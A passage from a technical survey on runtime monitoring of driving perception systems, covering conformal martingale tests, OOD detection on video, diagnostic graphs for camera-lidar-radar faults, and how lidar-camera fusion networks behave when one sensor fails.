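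The test also accepts a false object that stays in place. If the detector reports a bike rack as a pedestrian and the measured position scatters by the usual 0.4 metres, the average ratio is 0.78, the same as for a real person standing still.

A monitor can also compare an object's class over time. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) quotes a rule from earlier work that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should still be classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. A simpler rule that flagged any change of class would have raised an alert 5.2 seconds before the impact in the Tempe crash, but it would also raise one whenever a distant object became clear enough to classify correctly.

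### Accumulating evidence from OOD scores

A monitor can also accumulate OOD scores over a sequence of frames. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, traces such tests to Abraham Wald's work in 1945. The running total described for sensor faults is one such test, but it requires knowing how often frames are flagged for both healthy and faulty sensors. A conformal martingale is another such test, and it requires only familiar data.

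The monitor first converts each OOD score into a p-value, the share of familiar calibration inputs that look at least as unusual as the new input. A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1% do. If the new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely.

The monitor then starts with a value M of 1 and multiplies it by a factor for each frame. In the power martingale, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, the factor is

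ε × p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The average factor over all p-values is exactly 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game and has no tendency to grow as long as the inputs are familiar.

Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these tests, uses an α of 0.001, so the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000. Five frames in a row with a p-value of 0.01 are enough to trigger it, because each multiplies M by 5 and 5⁵ = 3,125. A single such frame is unremarkable, since one familiar frame in 100 has a p-value that low.

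This monitor reacts more slowly after a long uneventful drive. Typical familiar frames reduce M to around 4 × 10⁻⁹ after 100 frames, so the same unusual frames would have to recur 17 times instead of five to trigger an alarm. The software includes a variant that effectively restarts the test at different times, which makes it more sensitive to late changes while still limiting false alarms.

### Neighbouring frames are not independent

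These guarantees fail on ordinary video because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a familiar but rare road sign gives a p-value of 0.04 and stays in view for eight frames. Each frame multiplies M by 2.5, so M grows by a factor of 1,526 and can set off the alarm. But the eight frames provide little more evidence than one, and one in 25 familiar frames looks at least this unusual.

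Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the martingale keeps growing even on familiar driving video. They calculate it over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames, so old frames drop out. They argue that frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise and are therefore approximately exchangeable. But this doesn't make them exchangeable with the calibration images. Ten near-copies of one slightly unusual frame still count as ten pieces of evidence, so the alarm threshold has to come from experiments instead of Ville's inequality.

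The test used a simulated emergency braking system whose network estimates the distance to a stopped car. The network had been trained with rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. In 92 of the 200 test drives, the rain setting rose above 20. In one of these, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

Across six settings, the sliding-window monitor missed none of the 92 drives and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. On average, the monitor took 12 to 21 frames to detect the rain after the rain setting passed 20. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so a car travelling at 25 metres a second would cover 15 to 26 metres in that time. Part of the delay is harmless, because the rain increased gradually and a rain setting of 21 is hardly different from 20. The results may overstate the method's performance, since Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm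 settings that kept the delay short and don't describe a separate set of drives for this search.

A second version compared each frame with several reconstructions that another network made of it. It was about as accurate, but with 20 reconstructions it took 75 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) instead treat a whole window of frames as one input, to detect changes that no single frame reveals, such as a skidding car or a frozen camera. Two detectors that score each frame separately performed poorly on simulated frozen video.

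The network learns to recognise how a short clip was altered, for example by shuffling, reversing or speeding it up, and its errors serve as the OOD score. Frozen video should produce large errors, because a clip of identical images looks the same after any of these changes. The method applies several random alterations to each clip and combines the resulting p-values into one. For example, two independent p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056.

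The limit on false alarms assumes that the test clip and the calibration clips are independent samples from the same distribution. That is plausible if each clip comes from a different drive, but not if the clips overlap within one drive. Combining the p-values is also questionable, because p-values from the same clip may not be independent.

An engineer can avoid the problem of dependence between frames by calibrating on whole drives. With 99 fault-free drives, for example, the engineer records the highest OOD score in each and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, at most 5% of comparable new drives will then produce a false alarm, however strongly their frames depend on each other. Stricter limits require more data, and a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 drives requires at least 999 fault-free drives.

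*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts conformal calibration to a monitor that runs repeatedly along one trajectory, but its guarantee concerns missed faults, meaning that the monitor must trigger with high probability when perception fails. Calibrating the monitor requires recordings for which the correct perception outputs are known.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) rejects exchangeability as generally inappropriate for such sequences and tests whether observations still fit a model of how the system changes over time. The same principle applies to innovations, the differences between measured and predicted values. A pedestrian's successive positions are strongly dependent, but their innovations are not when the motion model is correct. This works for positions because trackers have good models of motion, but no comparable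 model predicts how a kangaroo's OOD score should change as a car approaches it.

### Video data sets of unfamiliar objects

Testing any of these methods on unfamiliar objects requires labelled video. In 2022, Maag, Chan and colleagues published what they describe as the first annotated video sequences for OOD segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects (*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*).

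| Data set | Sequences | Objects | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Obstacle Sequences | 20 real | 13 types, such as bags, umbrellas and toys | 1,129 frames |
| CARLA-WildLife | 26 simulated | 18 types, such as dogs, canoes and balls | All frames |
| Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences | 44 real | Mostly moving dogs, balls, skateboards and bags | None |

The labelled real set covers only about six minutes of video, recorded at 25 frames a second, and the researchers labelled every eighth frame. The car approaches stationary objects from only 20 metres away, which is too close to test detection at motorway speeds. The real moving objects have no labels, so the data cannot be used to measure how accurately a tracker follows a running dog.

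Maag and colleagues also tested a simple tracker. A network marks road pixels where its predictions are uncertain, a second model removes regions that are probably false detections, and the tracker links the remaining regions across successive frames if they overlap or lie close together.

| Result | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels flagged when 95% of OOD pixels are caught | 1.26% | 1.38% |
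| Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | −8.3% | 40.4% |
| Objects tracked in at least 80% of frames | 9 of 26 | 24 of 62 |
| Objects tracked in less than 20% of frames | 3 of 26 | 8 of 62 |

On real video, the tracking errors outnumbered the objects, even though the pixel-level results look excellent. Maag and colleagues attribute the errors to false regions. Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the road's pixels, those pixels can form many small regions, each of which counts as a false object.

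*Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) combines a newer segmentation network with similar tracking. It lets users search recorded drives for unfamiliar obstacles with a text query such as "dog", for example after a collision. The method discards any track shorter than ten frames, assuming that a real obstacle stays in view longer. At 25 frames a second, this removes flickering errors that last less than 0.4 seconds. It doesn't remove a stain on the lens that the network marks in every frame, so the system needs another source of evidence.

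### A person in the camera image but not in the lidar data

Suppose the camera reports a person 20 metres ahead and the lidar reports nothing there. Comparing the two outputs reveals the disagreement immediately, but it could have several causes. The camera may have mistaken a billboard for a person, or the lidar detector may have missed a real person. Both sensors may also be right if their data come from slightly different times.

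Probabilities help only if the system knows how reliable each sensor is at that moment. The table starts from even odds that a person is there and treats the sensors' errors as independent. As in the earlier tracking examples, a confident camera detection multiplies the odds by 18, and a missing lidar detection multiplies them by 0.1.

| Situation | Camera factor | Lidar factor | Probability of a person |
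|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work as assumed | 18 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| The input is unfamiliar to the camera's detector | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Dirt blocks the lidar in that direction | 18 | 1 | 0.95 |

The same two reports appear in every row, so the system can't tell from their disagreement alone which row applies. Braking is clearly sensible in one row and probably unnecessary in another.

When the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar does not, a third sensor such as radar can show which is wrong, if at most one of the three is. If the radar detects an object in the same place, the lidar is wrong. If the radar should detect a person there but detects nothing, the camera is wrong. But a radar echo confirms only that something reflects radio waves, so the metal frame of a billboard could appear to confirm a pedestrian printed on it.

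Knowing what each sensor can observe may resolve a disagreement between two sensors without a third. If the lidar detects pedestrians reliably only up to 80 metres and the camera places a person at 120 metres, the lidar's failure to detect the person is not evidence that no one is there. The same applies if a parked van blocks the lidar's view but not the camera's.

The lidar data may also show that the spot where the camera places the person is empty, because the beams pass through it and return from a wall ten metres behind. The person may still be real but at a different distance, so the system should check the lidar points along the whole line of sight before it rejects the detection.

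### How many units it takes to locate a fault

Computer engineers studied a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted machines with several processors to find their own faulty parts. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies that work to perception, representing each unit as a node in a graph and each test of one unit by another as an edge.

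In the model that Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967, identifying up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units, so one fault requires at least three. With only 2t, the units could split into two equal halves, with each unit passing those in its own half and failing those in the other. The test results would be the same whichever half was faulty. The camera and lidar are the smallest example, with t = 1.

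The result depends on several assumptions:

- No more than t units are faulty.
- A working unit always gives the correct result when it tests another unit.
- A faulty unit may give any result, so its tests are worthless.
- All units perform the same computation, so their outputs should agree.

Locating t faults requires 2t + 1 units, but that number is not always enough. Suppose five units form a ring in which each tests only the next. If unit 5 works and correctly reports that unit 1 is faulty, unit 2 still has no reliable test, because only unit 1 tests it. The ring can locate one fault but not two, even though 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. To locate two faults, at least two other units must test each unit, and the tests must also connect the units in a suitable pattern.

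Perception systems fit these assumptions poorly. A camera and a lidar don't perform the same computation, and two working sensors can disagree because they see different areas. Fog can also affect the camera and lidar at the same time. Locating both faults requires t to be 2, and three sensors are too few for that.

### Diagnostic graphs

In a 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues adapted the graph to perception. Their version lists each module's failure modes separately, instead of marking the whole module as working or faulty, and links every test to the failures it can reveal. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator.

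Apollo's camera, lidar and radar modules and its fusion stage each output a list of obstacles. The monitor compares six pairs of these lists, with three tests for each pair:

1. **Missing or false objects.** The test fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles.
2. **Wrong positions.** It fails if two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart.
3. **Wrong classes.** It fails if two matched obstacles have different classes.

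The tests consider only the area near the road that both sensors cover. The first test, which compares the number of obstacles, is crude. If the camera reports a person pictured on a billboard and misses a deer, while the lidar reports only the deer, both lists contain one obstacle and the test passes. The second test may then fail, but it will indicate a wrong position instead of a deer that the camera missed.

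The monitor has to use the 18 test results to infer which failures are present. One algorithm looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the failed tests. Another uses a factor graph to calculate the most likely set from failure rates and test reliabilities learned in advance. Antonante and colleagues compared these algorithms with two simple rules. One rule flags both modules in a failed test, and the other flags only the module that designers consider less reliable.

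The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on individual failures (identification) and on whether anything has failed (detection). Both columns cover modules and their outputs together.

| Method | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30% | 76.67% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.06% | 89.09% |
| Suspect the less reliable module | 92.39% | 89.09% |
| Suspect both modules | 84.85% | 89.09% |

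The factor graph was best at identifying failures, but only by 0.9 percentage points over a fixed ranking of the sensors. It was much worse at detecting them than the other three methods, which raise an alarm whenever any test fails, because it can classify a failed test as a false alarm. A system could therefore raise the alarm on any failed test and use the factor graph to look for the cause.

The identification figures are also inflated, because most failures are absent most of the time and a monitor gets credit for each absent failure it leaves unflagged. The factor graph found 67% of the failures that were present, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. The test set has only 165 samples. The researchers ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, so if they split the samples at random, some test samples would be nearly identical to training samples.

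Adding the previous moment's results to the graph raised the smallest-set method's detection from 89.09% to 93.25%, though the two figures come from slightly different test sets. The same change raised the factor graph's identification accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The number of failures that Apollo's graph is guaranteed to locate depends on how far its tests can be trusted.

| Assumption about the tests | Failures guaranteed to be located |
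|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it checks is wrong | 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it checks is wrong | 3 |
| A test may pass whatever is wrong | 0 |

The first assumption is unrealistic for camera and lidar, because both may miss the same object and so agree. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge this, but the noisy-OR model they propose for probabilistic tests makes a double failure easier to detect than a single one. If a test has a 90% chance of revealing each failure and no false alarms, it has a 10% chance of passing when one sensor has failed and a 1% chance when both have. In contrast, a comparison between two sensors that miss the same animal always passes.

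This happened in one of their simulations, in which a deer crosses the road. At first, the radar detected the deer, the camera did not, and the deer was outside the lidar's view. The comparison failed, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as the cause 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres a second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor did not control the brakes.

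The deer then left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds and no false alarms. Every run included the deer, so the results provide little information about false alarms in ordinary driving. At a constant speed, the first alarm came about 61 metres before the collision. That would be too late at 30 metres a second, when braking alone takes 75 metres.

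Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could predict that an obstacle which has left a sensor's view is probably still there. A tracker already makes such predictions, but they might not have been enough here. The deer was in view of the camera and lidar, so two missed detections could make a tracker drop it, as in the earlier pedestrian example. If the tracker recorded that the camera had already failed to detect the deer, it could ignore the camera's misses, but the lidar's would still count.

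## How fused systems behave when one sensor fails

A common argument for fitting several sensors to a car is that a healthy sensor makes up for a bad one, but this requires a fused detector that can use one sensor's data without the other's. If condensation fogs the camera, the lidar still measures a pedestrian's position, and if the lidar fails, the camera still shows her. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) reasonably proposes that when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. Many feature-level fusion networks fall short of this standard, especially when they lose the lidar.

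### Mean average precision and the nuScenes detection score

Most of the experiments use the nuScenes driving dataset and report two measures of accuracy. Average precision, used earlier to score the flagging of lidar points, here scores the detection of one class of object. It is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over progressively lower confidence thresholds, which let the detector find more of the true objects. In nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is close enough to a true object's centre, measured along the ground, and the score is averaged over four distance limits from 0.5 to 4 metres. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over ten classes.

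The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also includes the accuracy of the boxes:

NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) over five errors) / 10

The five errors concern position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. Errors above 1 count as 1. Because the errors cover only detected objects, NDS can remain fairly high when the detector misses most objects. For example, a detector with an mAP of 8% and an average error of 0.4 has an NDS of 34%. After a sensor failure, mAP is therefore the better guide to how many objects the system can still detect.

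### Why a blank input is not neutral

When a lidar fails completely, the network may receive an empty scan, and a failed camera may deliver an all-black image. If both sensors always worked during training, the network has not learned to treat either input as missing data. In its training data, an empty patch of the lidar grid usually meant that patch of road was empty.

Suppose a small network calculates its confidence that a pedestrian occupies one cell of the grid. It uses a lidar feature L and a camera feature C, each of which is 1 if that sensor's data show a person and 0 otherwise. After training, the formula is

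confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = 6L + 2C − 4.

| Situation | L | C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, both sensors working | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Empty road, both sensors working | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian, camera blank | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian, lidar blank | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

A detector trained on the camera alone might use x = 6C − 3 and give the same pedestrian a confidence of 0.95. The fused network receives the same image but gives her 0.12, because the zero from the lidar counts as evidence that nobody is there. The lidar has the larger weight in this example because its more precise position measurements make it more useful for placing boxes during training.

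Some networks also depend on the lidar by design. Yu and colleagues describe networks that project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the image features at that location to the point. Without lidar points, such a network has nothing to attach the image features to. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* that other networks use lidar features to propose where objects might be and treat the images only as a supplement.

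### Early tests without lidar or cameras

In 2022, Yu and colleagues removed all lidar points from the input of the fusion networks PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion. None of the networks found any objects on nuScenes or the Waymo driving dataset, although the camera images were intact.

Losing cameras usually did less damage, but the networks differed widely. With only the front one of six cameras left, TransFusion's mAP on nuScenes fell from 66.9% to 64.4%, while MVX-Net's fell from 61.0% to 17.5%. Yu and colleagues point out that TransFusion had little accuracy to lose, because adding cameras had raised its NDS by only 1.5 points.

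Another of their tests reproduced a fault they had seen in recordings from a commercial driving system. On a rainy day, a black car returned almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it returned the normal number. They imitated this by deleting all of an object's lidar points with a probability of 0.5 for each object and leaving the images unchanged. TransFusion's mAP fell to 34.6% and MVX-Net's to 34.0%, roughly half their original values. The networks apparently detected few of the objects that appeared only in the camera images. This fault would also be hard for a health monitor to detect, because the rest of the scan looks normal.

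*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) again found that fusion networks failed completely without lidar points, so its published test of lidar failure kept the points in a 90° sector ahead of the car. The table shows mAP.

| Network | Both sensors | Cameras and 90° of lidar | Lidar and black images |
|---|---|---|---|
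| BEVFusion | 68.5% | 7.9% | 62.5% |
| TransFusion | 64.5% | 3.4% | 57.6% |

BEVFusion reached 35.6% when trained on cameras alone and 64.7% when trained on lidar alone. The fused network therefore did slightly worse than the lidar-only version when it lost its cameras, and far worse than the camera-only version when it lost most of its lidar. Its NDS in the lidar test was still 33.4%, because the few objects it found had moderately accurate boxes.

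Bad images can also make a fused network perform worse than lidar alone. With artificially darkened images, BEVFusion's NDS was 67.9%, compared with 69.3% for the lidar-only version. The fused network still did better under the other camera corruptions tested.

Yu and colleagues tried to reduce these losses by training MVX-Net further on corrupted data. Its average mAP under camera and alignment problems rose from 44.3% to 49.1%, but under lidar problems it fell from 26.4% to 24.6%. The extra training therefore did not reduce the network's dependence on the lidar.

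### Training with sensors missing

Developers can instead remove all of one sensor's data at random during training while keeping the correct boxes as the target. The network then sees many examples in which the lidar grid is empty but pedestrians are present, so it learns not to predict an empty road from an empty grid alone. A completely empty grid can also indicate that the lidar has failed, since a working lidar in traffic almost never produces one.

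The network in *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) was trained this way, with a drop probability of 0.15. It kept 87.9% of its NDS and 85.2% of its mAP without cameras, and 79.7% of its NDS and 67.3% of its mAP without lidar. The result without lidar is a large improvement on networks that found nothing in that case, but losing a third of the detector's mAP is still a serious problem for a car.

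*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea more systematically. Separate encoders turn the camera and lidar data into two feature grids of the same size. If both sensors are available, the network averages the grids. If one sensor is missing, the network passes on the other's grid unchanged, so an empty grid never enters the average. The same later layers handle all three cases and train on every example three times: with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone.

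The table compares mAP when one sensor is lost completely. The MambaFusion values for missing sensors are calculated from the published percentages. UniBEV is an earlier network that Essl and colleagues used for comparison.

| Network | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 20.0% | 64.5% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 35.0% | 58.2% |
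| MambaFusion | 74.9% | 50.4% | 63.8% |

SB-BEVFusion nearly matches the lidar-only network tested by Xie and colleagues, but with cameras alone it performs much worse than UniBEV. Essl and colleagues suggest that UniBEV benefits from how it converts images into a top-down view. They may also have limited SB-BEVFusion's result by keeping the camera encoder fixed and training only the later layers.

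Without lidar, MambaFusion scores well above the older camera-only network's 35.6%, but it also uses more recent methods and eight successive frames. The paper reports the effect of removing several other parts of the network, but not the random dropping, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the dropping.

The MambaFusion results are also inconsistent. For the same network and validation set, one table gives an average position error of 0.618 metres and another gives 0.222 metres. The larger value cannot be right if the NDS is 77.9%, because the errors listed beside it would limit NDS to about 71%. The figures for missing sensors come from the developers as well, so an independent test would be valuable.

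### Weighting sensors by estimated reliability

SB-BEVFusion needs an external signal that identifies the missing sensor, which in a car would have to come from a health monitor. If the lidar returns an empty scan but the monitor reports it as working, the network averages the camera's features with features computed from the empty scan.

ReliFusion, a network by Sadeghian and colleagues, estimates how reliable each sensor is. During training, it learns to produce similar descriptions of the scene from matching camera and lidar data, and dissimilar ones when the data are corrupted. Another layer converts each sensor's description into a score between 0 and 1. To fuse the sensors, the network multiplies each one's features by its score and adds the results.

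Without lidar, ReliFusion's mAP fell from 70.6% to 24.6%. A version without its three main additions reached only 5.1%. Combining information across camera views and earlier frames raised this to 17.2%, a new way of exchanging features between the sensors raised it to 20.4%, and the reliability scores added the last 4.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from making better use of the images, and relatively little from recognising that the lidar was bad. DETR3D, a network built for cameras alone, reached 34.9%, so ReliFusion did not meet the standard either. (Its NDS without lidar is uncertain, because the paper gives both 28.7% and 39.7%.)

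ReliFusion did better when half of the objects lost their lidar points, with an mAP of 53.1% compared with 34.6% for TransFusion. However, BEVFusion reached 50.3%. This was a different network from the BEVFusion that Essl and colleagues tested, since two research groups used the name.

MambaFusion also needs no external signal in its published design, and it weights the sensors separately in each cell of the grid. For each cell, a small network calculates a gate g between 0 and 1 from the density of lidar points, the consistency of the camera views, the distance from the car and other cues. Other layers predict a variance for each sensor. The camera's share of the fused features is

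(g / camera variance) / (g / camera variance + (1 − g) / lidar variance).

When the camera variance is 4 and the lidar variance is 1, a g of 0.5 gives the camera a 20% share. If the lidar has few points in that cell and g rises to 0.9, the camera's share rises to 69%.

These variances resemble the measurement variance R of a Kalman filter, but the training term applied directly to them pushes them towards 1 and does not compare them with the detector's actual mistakes. They may work well as fusion weights, but a tracker should not use them as R without checking them against real position errors.

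MambaFusion also has a module that corrects small geometric errors between the camera and lidar grids. Rotating the cameras by 1° and shifting them by 10 centimetres lowered NDS by 3.2 points with this module and by 5.3 without it. Misalignment leaves both sensors' data looking normal, so a reliability score based on each sensor separately might not detect it.

### Partial loss can be worse than total loss

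Partial lidar data can be worse than none. MambaFusion's mAP was 46.0% when it lost part of the lidar's field of view, compared with 50.4% with no lidar at all. A likely reason is that randomly dropping the lidar input during training teaches the network to recognise a completely empty grid, while a grid with one empty sector still looks like a working lidar beside an open area. The network may then treat the missing echoes as evidence against objects that the cameras show.

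UniBEV also scored lower with the most severe reduction in lidar beams (39.8% NDS) than with cameras alone (42.4%).

The difference was much larger for SB-BEVFusion in fog. Its NDS was 35.7% at the highest severity of what Essl and colleagues label "camera fog", compared with 69.6% with no camera data. If the fog altered only the images, as the label suggests, a monitor that switched off the cameras would have nearly doubled the score. The network treats a badly fogged camera as available, so the camera still supplies half of the average.

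However, a degraded sensor can still be worth using. With the most severe loss of lidar beams, SB-BEVFusion had an NDS of 31.9%, compared with 24.4% for cameras alone, so its lidar should stay on, whereas UniBEV's should be switched off at the same severity. Engineers therefore have to measure the severity at which each network does better without the sensor.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the sensor. On clean data, switching off SB-BEVFusion's cameras lowers NDS only from 69.7% to 69.6%, although mAP falls by 2.9 points. Switching off the lidar lowers NDS by 45 points. A health monitor for this network could therefore disable the cameras on weak evidence of a fault but should require strong evidence before disabling the lidar. This conclusion applies only to 3D object detection, because cameras may still be essential for other tasks, such as reading traffic lights.

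Other types of corruption had widely varying effects on MambaFusion:

| Corruption | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9% |
| Gaussian noise in the camera images | 74.6% |
| Motion blur | 73.8% |
| Gaussian noise in the lidar data | 62.5% |
| Snow | 65.2% |
| Fog | 66.5% |
| Uncorrected motion during the lidar scan | 51.0% |

The network handled noisy images well because it could rely on the lidar, but noisy lidar data hurt its performance more. Snow was difficult because it affected both sensors. RoboFusion, a network with a lower mAP on clean data, did better in snow (67.1%) and fog (67.0%).

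In tests by Yu and colleagues, networks coped better with one missing camera than with dirty lenses, but not when five cameras were missing. MVX-Net's mAP was 45.5% with dirty lenses and 17.5% when only the front camera was left. The results therefore only partly support their conclusion that networks cope better with a missing image than with a dirty lens.

### Deliberate changes to one sensor

An attacker can defeat some fused detectors by altering one sensor's input. Blocking every lidar echo would have been enough to defeat the three networks that Yu and colleagues tested in 2022, even with the cameras untouched. Subtler changes may be more dangerous because they need not look like a fault. Randomly dropping sensors during training prepares a network for missing data, but an attacker can supply wrong data that look reliable. If the network weights sensors by a reliability score, the altered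 sensor may then contribute a large share of the fused features.

A separate detector for each sensor limits the damage, because altered camera data cannot change what the lidar detector reports.

### Fusing detections instead of features

Yu and colleagues argue that if a fused network cannot meet their standard, developers should use two separate networks and combine their outputs. If the lidar fails, the camera's detector still works as before. With the networks Xie and colleagues tested, such a system could fall back on a camera detector with an mAP of 35.6%, instead of a fused network with 7.9%. However, developers have to maintain more modules and usually cannot train them together.

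This fallback works only if the fusion stage handles the failed sensor correctly. A Kalman filter treats a missing measurement as no information about position, so it makes its normal prediction without correcting it. But missed detections from a dead lidar can still lower the existence probability, as with the dead sector described earlier.

Suppose the camera keeps detecting the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.8, which multiplies the odds that she exists by 2.7, as in the earlier example. The dead lidar misses her every time, which multiplies the odds by 0.1. Together they multiply the odds by 0.27 in each frame. An existence probability of 0.95 falls to 0.84, 0.58 and then 0.27, so the tracker drops her after three frames, although the camera detected her in all of them. If the system detects that the lidar has failed, the tracker can leave out the factor of 0.1.

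A degraded sensor that still reports detections causes a different problem. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View* (Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues, 2025) tested track-level fusion separately from the detectors. The study took the true boxes of about 145,000 objects in nuScenes and added random errors to create several noisy sets of detections. Position and orientation errors increased with distance from the sensor. A Kalman filter then combined the sets, using each detection's known noise level to set the measurement noise covariance, R.

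The filter produced position and orientation errors up to three times lower than simpler fusion methods, and it found at least 99.5% of the objects. But in the test, the filter had the correct noise level for each source and the errors averaged zero, neither of which would be true in a car. For example, a fogged camera that consistently places pedestrians too far away violates both conditions. The researchers also assumed that every class was correct, so the result does not cover misclassified objects, such as a kangaroo reported as a cyclist.

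Knowing a sensor's noise level can greatly reduce the error in the combined position. Suppose a healthy sensor measures the pedestrian's position correctly with a variance of 0.04 m², and a degraded sensor is wrong by 2.5 metres. If the fusion stage assigns the degraded sensor a variance of 4 m², the combined position is wrong by 2.5 centimetres. If it assigns both sensors 0.04 m², the error is 1.25 metres, and the combined position's stated variance falls to 0.02 m².

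Fadili and colleagues' filter can also use measurements that arrive late. It returns to the estimate stored for the time of the measurement, corrects it with the measurement, and predicts forward to the present. This helps when a cable or computer delays one sensor's data, if the timestamp is correct.

Sensors with separate detectors can still depend on each other. Cheng and Cao calculate the geometric relation between radar and camera from features that both sensors observe, then use it to place the camera's detections on the radar's map. If the radar fails, the tracker could presumably keep using the last known relation but could not correct it if the camera later moved in its mounting.

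A feature-level network that keeps working after a sensor fails should also report the failure to the tracker. Suppose losing the lidar reduces the chance of detecting a pedestrian in each frame from 90% to 60%. Each miss should then multiply the odds that she exists by about 0.4, but a tracker still set to 90% will multiply them by about 0.1. After two misses, an existence probability of 0.95 should fall to 0.75, but this tracker lowers it to 0.16 and drops her track. If misses are independent, the chance of missing her in any two successive frames rises from 1% to 16%, so this would happen often.

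## Why single-sensor detection results may not hold after fusion

A developer tests one OOD detector on the camera and another on the lidar, finds that both work well, and concludes that fusing the two sensors protects the car against unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. OOD scores still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the network computes them from fused features.
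2. The sensors' errors are independent, so one sensor usually catches what the other misses.
3. Thresholds that suit each sensor alone also suit the combination.
4. The fusion stage can make good use of a flag.

A system with a separate detector for each sensor doesn't need the first premise, but it still needs the other three.

### OOD scores on fused features

The best support for scoring fused features comes from research on recognising human actions in video. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assembles a benchmark of more than 85,000 clips from five existing collections. Its classifiers use up to three modalities: images, sound and optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between frames). A separate network extracts features from each modality, and a final classifier works on the joined features. On HMDB51, one of the collections, combining images with optical flow substantially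 improved OOD detection over either modality alone, without special training.

But a score that works on one set of fused features can fail on another. The table below shows FPR95 values from Dong and colleagues, who trained each classifier on some of a collection's actions and treated the rest as OOD.

| Collection | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
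| UCF101 | 22.1% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| HMDB51 | 44.7% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Kinetics-600 | 64.1% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 93.5% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 98.7% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of these four scores on the first two collections and worse than chance on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.358 and 0.430. An engineer who had tested only on UCF101 would have picked the worst score for Kinetics-600. All these results are for fused features, so fusion may not be the cause of the failure.

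Fusion can weaken a distance score by adding features that a fault does not affect. Suppose the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance computed from ten independent, normally distributed camera features, each with a variance of 1. Familiar images have an average score of 10, and dirt on the lens raises that average by 20. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, the score catches about 89% of the dirty ones. If the network adds 90 lidar features that the dirt does not affect, the average for familiar inputs rises to 100 and its random variation roughly triples. The dirt still adds only 20, so when the threshold is reset to pass 95% of familiar inputs, the score catches about 38% of the dirty images.

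Dong and colleagues also ran a separate classifier on each modality and measured how much the two predictions differed by summing the absolute differences between their class confidences. The sum is 0 for identical predictions and at most 2. On HMDB51, it averaged 0.63 for familiar actions and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones. They attribute the gap to training, which teaches both classifiers to give the same answer for familiar actions but not for unfamiliar ones, where each prediction depends on the classifier's own modality.

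They then trained networks to agree on the correct class and disagree about the others. This lowered the FPR95 of the softmax score from 22.1% to 7.1% on UCF101, but only from 64.1% to 63.0% on Kinetics-600.

### Comparing the fused prediction with the separate ones

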